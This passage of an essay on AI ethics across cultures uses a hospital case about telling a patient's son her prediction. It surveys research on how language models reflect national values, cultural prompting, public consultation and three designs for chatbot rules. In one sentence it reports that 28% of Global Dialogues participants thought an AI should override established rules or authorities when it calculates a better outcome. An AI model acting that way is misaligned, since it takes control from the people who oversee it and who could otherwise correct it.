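The proposal is mainly about advanced AI that people might lose control of, so it would be unfair to expect the proposal to include a consent form. But the first guardrail has the same weakness as many broad principles. The government's wording is that AI "does what we want", and the patient, her son and the hospital managers may want different things. The guardrails on reporting and inspection are more definite. An inspector can check whether a company reported an incident on time without deciding whose ethics is right, and governments could accept the duty to report for quite different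 reasons.

### What a thin principle can decide

All these efforts face the same difficulty. If one rule forbids everything that another forbids, and more, anyone who accepts the stricter rule can also accept the looser one. The looser rule will therefore have at least as much support, but it will settle fewer disputes. The table shows four possible rules for the hospital, each of which includes the ones above it.

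| The hospital may not give the prediction to | Request that this newly rules out |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, unless the patient agrees | An employer asks without her agreement |
| Relatives she has excluded | Her son asks after she has said no |
| Relatives she has not mentioned | Her son asks and she has said nothing |
| Anyone else, even if she wants them to know | Her son asks and she has said yes |

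The Kantian, Confucian, Islamic and Ubuntu arguments all support the first rule. A defender of family decision-making may already object to the second. O'Neill's argument supports the third. The fourth is the donor's original condition, that only the patient hears the result. It is the strictest rule and probably the hardest to defend, because it overrides the patient in the name of protecting her.

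A principle such as "respect the patient's dignity" is too vague to include in the table. Rueda and colleagues, cited by Coeckelbergh, point out that people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

But the number of disputes a rule settles is a poor measure of its value, because a thin rule may still settle the cases that matter most. A rule that keeps predictions from employers could save patients' jobs, even if the hospital never resolves the question about sons.

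People can sometimes make more progress by agreeing on a procedure. If the hospital asks each patient whom to tell, she can choose privacy, name her son or leave everything to her family. This leaves a lot of room for difference, but it isn't neutral. A strict defender of family authority could object that asking the patient already treats the decision as hers. That objection seems weaker than the patient's claim to be asked, but no method of finding common ground can eliminate it.

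### Who draws the line?

Someone has to decide when a local interpretation becomes a violation. Under the G20 statement, each government would mostly judge for itself. Governments know local conditions and can answer to local voters, but they can also use culture to excuse violations, so they shouldn't make the final decision.

The independent experts in Britain's proposal would be better able to judge whether a company had tested its system properly, but they would have no special authority on whether a family can consent for a patient, because that isn't a technical question.

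European countries have a more developed arrangement, in which the European Court of Human Rights gives governments some discretion (a "margin of appreciation") in how they apply shared rights and decides when they have gone too far. In *Z v Finland* (1997), the court found that the right to privacy allowed one Finnish practice but not two others. The authorities had made a woman's doctors give evidence about her HIV infection at her husband's trial, which the court accepted because the criminal case was important. But it ruled that an appeal court had violated her privacy by revealing her name and condition in its judgment, and that opening the medical evidence to the public after only ten years would violate it too.

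No court has that authority over AI principles worldwide, and governments that insist on sovereignty are unlikely to create one soon. A hospital or a country could still copy the division of labour. A local body in which patients have a strong voice would write the rule, and an outside body would hear complaints about it without considering which rule it would have preferred. The outside body would ask whether the patient knew about the rule, whether she could refuse without losing her treatment, and whether the people who cited "local culture" to defend the rule also gained from it.

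Such a body would need its own money and powers. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that speakers in Geneva observed that many African countries sign treaties without implementing them at home. A patient who has written "do not tell my son" gains little from a right of appeal if the only office that hears complaints belongs to the hospital that called the son.

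## Can one AI system serve societies with different values?

After the hospital calls him, the eldest son might ask a chatbot whether to tell his mother what the system predicted. A government can sign a declaration on autonomy and leave the details for later, but the chatbot answers him within seconds. Its answer depends on choices a company made long before he asked. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it further to favor some answers over others. The same company usually trains the model, writes its rules of conduct and offers it in many countries. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

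That answer may even depend on the language he uses. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (2026), models rated the same case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese and were more likely to recommend a therapist.

### Putting a model on the map

Researchers often compare a model's answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries and territories about religion, family, politics and similar matters. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with five versions of OpenAI's GPT:

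1. They took the ten survey questions behind a well-known map of the world's cultures. One asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.
2. They told the model to answer as "an average human being", and repeated each question with slightly different descriptions, such as "a typical person".
3. They combined the answers into two scores, as the survey's researchers do for people. One score runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation.
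4. They measured how far the model was from each of 107 countries and territories on the map.

If x and y are the two scores, the distance is

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

The values expressed by GPT-4o, released in 2024, were closer to Finland's (a distance of 0.20) than to Jordan's (4.10). All five GPT versions leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

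Each country is a single point on this map, which hides the disagreement inside it. On a question scored from 1 to 10, an average of 5.5 could mean that everyone is near the middle, or that half the people answered 1 and the other half 10. In the second case, a model that answered 5.5 would match the country's average but would be far from every person's answer.

### Does it help to ask in the local language?

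Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model picks up local values from the local language. People in the World Values Survey and a similar European survey had rated 13 actions, such as taking a bribe or getting divorced, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every survey language, using the original wording, and averaged the answers. Where a country had several languages, they weighted each by its share of the interviews, so German made up about 70% of Switzerland's score, French 25% and Italian 5%.

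The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world than people's answers did, mainly on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger. The model's answers condemned bribery and tax cheating almost everywhere. On political violence, they varied more between countries than people's did.

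The method causes some of this compression. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so Kenya's score comes mostly from the same answers as Britain's. But a real chatbot has the same problem when its only information about a user is their language. A more serious limit is that the study covers only one small model, which is now old.

Other studies disagree about how much language helps. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that language can steer models significantly towards a country's opinions. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, warn that a model can be fluent in a language without representing its speakers' values. According to *Clash of Languages* (2026), the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language, but in no fixed direction. Two languages that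 are far apart on one topic may be close on another, or their positions may be reversed.

### Telling the model where someone is from

Tao and colleagues also tried "cultural prompting", telling the model to answer like a person born and living in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of the countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But telling the model to answer like a person from Finland increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

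Cultural prompting has remained unreliable in newer models. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), it helped seven of eight models across six countries, but GPT-5's answers came close only to those of the United States. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts, which improved average alignment but still failed for some countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 40 countries. The models generally placed countries near their latest survey positions, but lagged several years behind and rarely reproduced a change in the direction a country was moving.

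How someone mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions. They first measured the gap, from 0 to 1, between a model's answer to the plain English question and the answers of people in each country. The table shows how much of that gap each change closed. A negative number means the model moved further from people's answers.

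| Change to the question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from" it | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from there answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

When GPT-5.4 was asked for a prediction, its gap from local opinion shrank by about a fifth from 0.343. When the user only mentioned being from the country, as people do in practice, its answers changed but hardly moved towards local opinion.

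Predicting people's views is also a different task from advising them. A model may correctly predict what most people in Jordan think about divorce, but that doesn't determine what it should tell a woman in Amman who wants a divorce.

### How stable are the answers?

Small changes to a questionnaire can shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that this often happened when they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words.

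Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping exercise with 12 models. They again found a Western lean, with every model they could place, including the Chinese ones, in the self-expression half of the map. The exact positions were much less reliable. In 42% of model-question pairs, the variation caused by chance and wording was larger than the variation between models. In the most extreme case, a change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the map.

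Two models refused to answer some questions, so they couldn't be placed. Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, which are among the topics that divide countries most. So the claim that models lean Western is fairly solid, but a claim that one of them is closest to Finland is not.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked three models to advise users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers to related questions. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata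 attributes to outdated stereotypes.

That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the advice was much the same for everyone. Nigeria is at the collectivist end of the study's survey scale and Japan is at the individualist end, so uniform advice would also produce this pattern. It is also doubtful that a 4 for advice means the same as a 4 on a survey question about divorce.

### Asking the public

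A company can instead ask people directly how its model should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which excluded most people in many of the countries where OpenAI has users.

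Another model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The mismatches mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and that training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain some of the agreement.

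OpenAI turned the disagreements into draft rules in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the drafts alongside other concerns, such as whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a large scale. According to LLMBase, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content meant for a broad audience, rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

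The participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI describes changes to its written rules but reports no test comparing the model's behavior before and after them, so the effect on users is unknown.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a larger consultation called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and discuss them through an AI-assisted system. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds with over 10,000. Global Dialogues found that 28% of participants thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

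The project turns public views into tests rather than rules. For example, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias, and this work produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging models' answers. Samiksha, a newer programme in India, has paid workers to write and evaluate questions about health, farming, education and law, and has more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages. Tests like these can reveal failures that a values survey would miss. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, most models gave generic answers to practical questions about voting, often even when the question included local details.

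The Collective Intelligence Project reports that its tests influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it doesn't name a model or describe a change. The clearest case of public input changing a model dates from 2023, when the project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. That model showed less social bias than a comparison model on a standard test, but nobody outside the United States had a vote.

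### Three designs

Suppose the son asks the chatbot to help him keep the prediction from his mother. The company could have one set of rules for everyone, rules that vary by country, or rules that vary by user within fixed limits.

With one set of rules, the chatbot might always suggest finding out how much the mother wants to know. The outcome would still vary, because mothers will give different answers. Outsiders can also inspect one set of rules more easily than a hundred. But a company would be choosing for hundreds of millions of people who can't vote it out. They would have less recourse than the nurse who resented the donor's rule, who could at least complain to the hospital's managers. The evidence also suggests that the company's choices will lean Western.

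If the rules varied by country, the chatbot could help with the secret in one place and refuse in another. Some variation is unavoidable, because countries have different laws on medical records. But also varying the values would mean treating the mother as a typical member of her nation. The Chinese cancer studies showed that patients and their relatives can want different things. In the 13-country survey on generative AI, people in the same country disagreed even about whether AI should leave parts of their culture alone.

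Training a model on national survey data can make the stereotyping worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models this way in *Aligned but Flattened*. All six matched people's answers better afterwards, but they also gave more uniform answers when they played people from different countries. On a measure of how much answers differed, real people scored 37.9 and every retrained model scored below 11.

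The usual way of scoring a match helps to explain this. Suppose that 60% of people in a country answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time, as the population does, will match only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

So a developer who aims for the best score will end up with a model that ignores the 40%.

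Buying a locally made model may not help either. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models put more weight on autonomy and Chinese models on harmony, so a model's origin can matter. But when Wedgwood and colleagues tested models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, none predicted local opinion better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

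It is also unclear who would write each country's rules. A repressive government could declare that criticising officials offends national values, and a company that wanted to stay in the market might train its model accordingly. Surveys offer little protection against this. Daryani and colleagues point out that the questions missing from surveys tend to be those on sensitive political and moral topics in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Even an honest survey can be a bad source of rules. If most people in a country think homosexuality is never justifiable, a chatbot that followed the survey would repeat that view to a gay man who had asked it for advice because he couldn't ask his neighbours.

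Under the third design, users adjust the model themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes this kind of customisation within guardrails. The son could tell the chatbot that his faith or his family's customs matter to him, so it wouldn't have to guess this from his nationality. One worry is that people will hear only what they already believe. In the Global Dialogues, 47% of participants said talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs, and a chatbot that adopts its user's values could easily add to this effect.

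A more serious problem is that the son is the user, but the secret concerns his mother. If his settings determine the answer, he applies his values to her. The fixed limits therefore have to protect people outside the conversation. Someone has to write those limits for every country, which reopens the argument over a shared minimum.

Even so, this design seems the best of the three, because the son can correct a wrong guess about his values but can't easily change his nationality. The limits could also rule out fairly little. The chatbot could discuss his fears, explain how other families have handled such news and help him ask his mother how much she wants to hear, all in the terms of his own religion. But in any country, it should refuse to write a fake letter from the hospital telling her that she is well.
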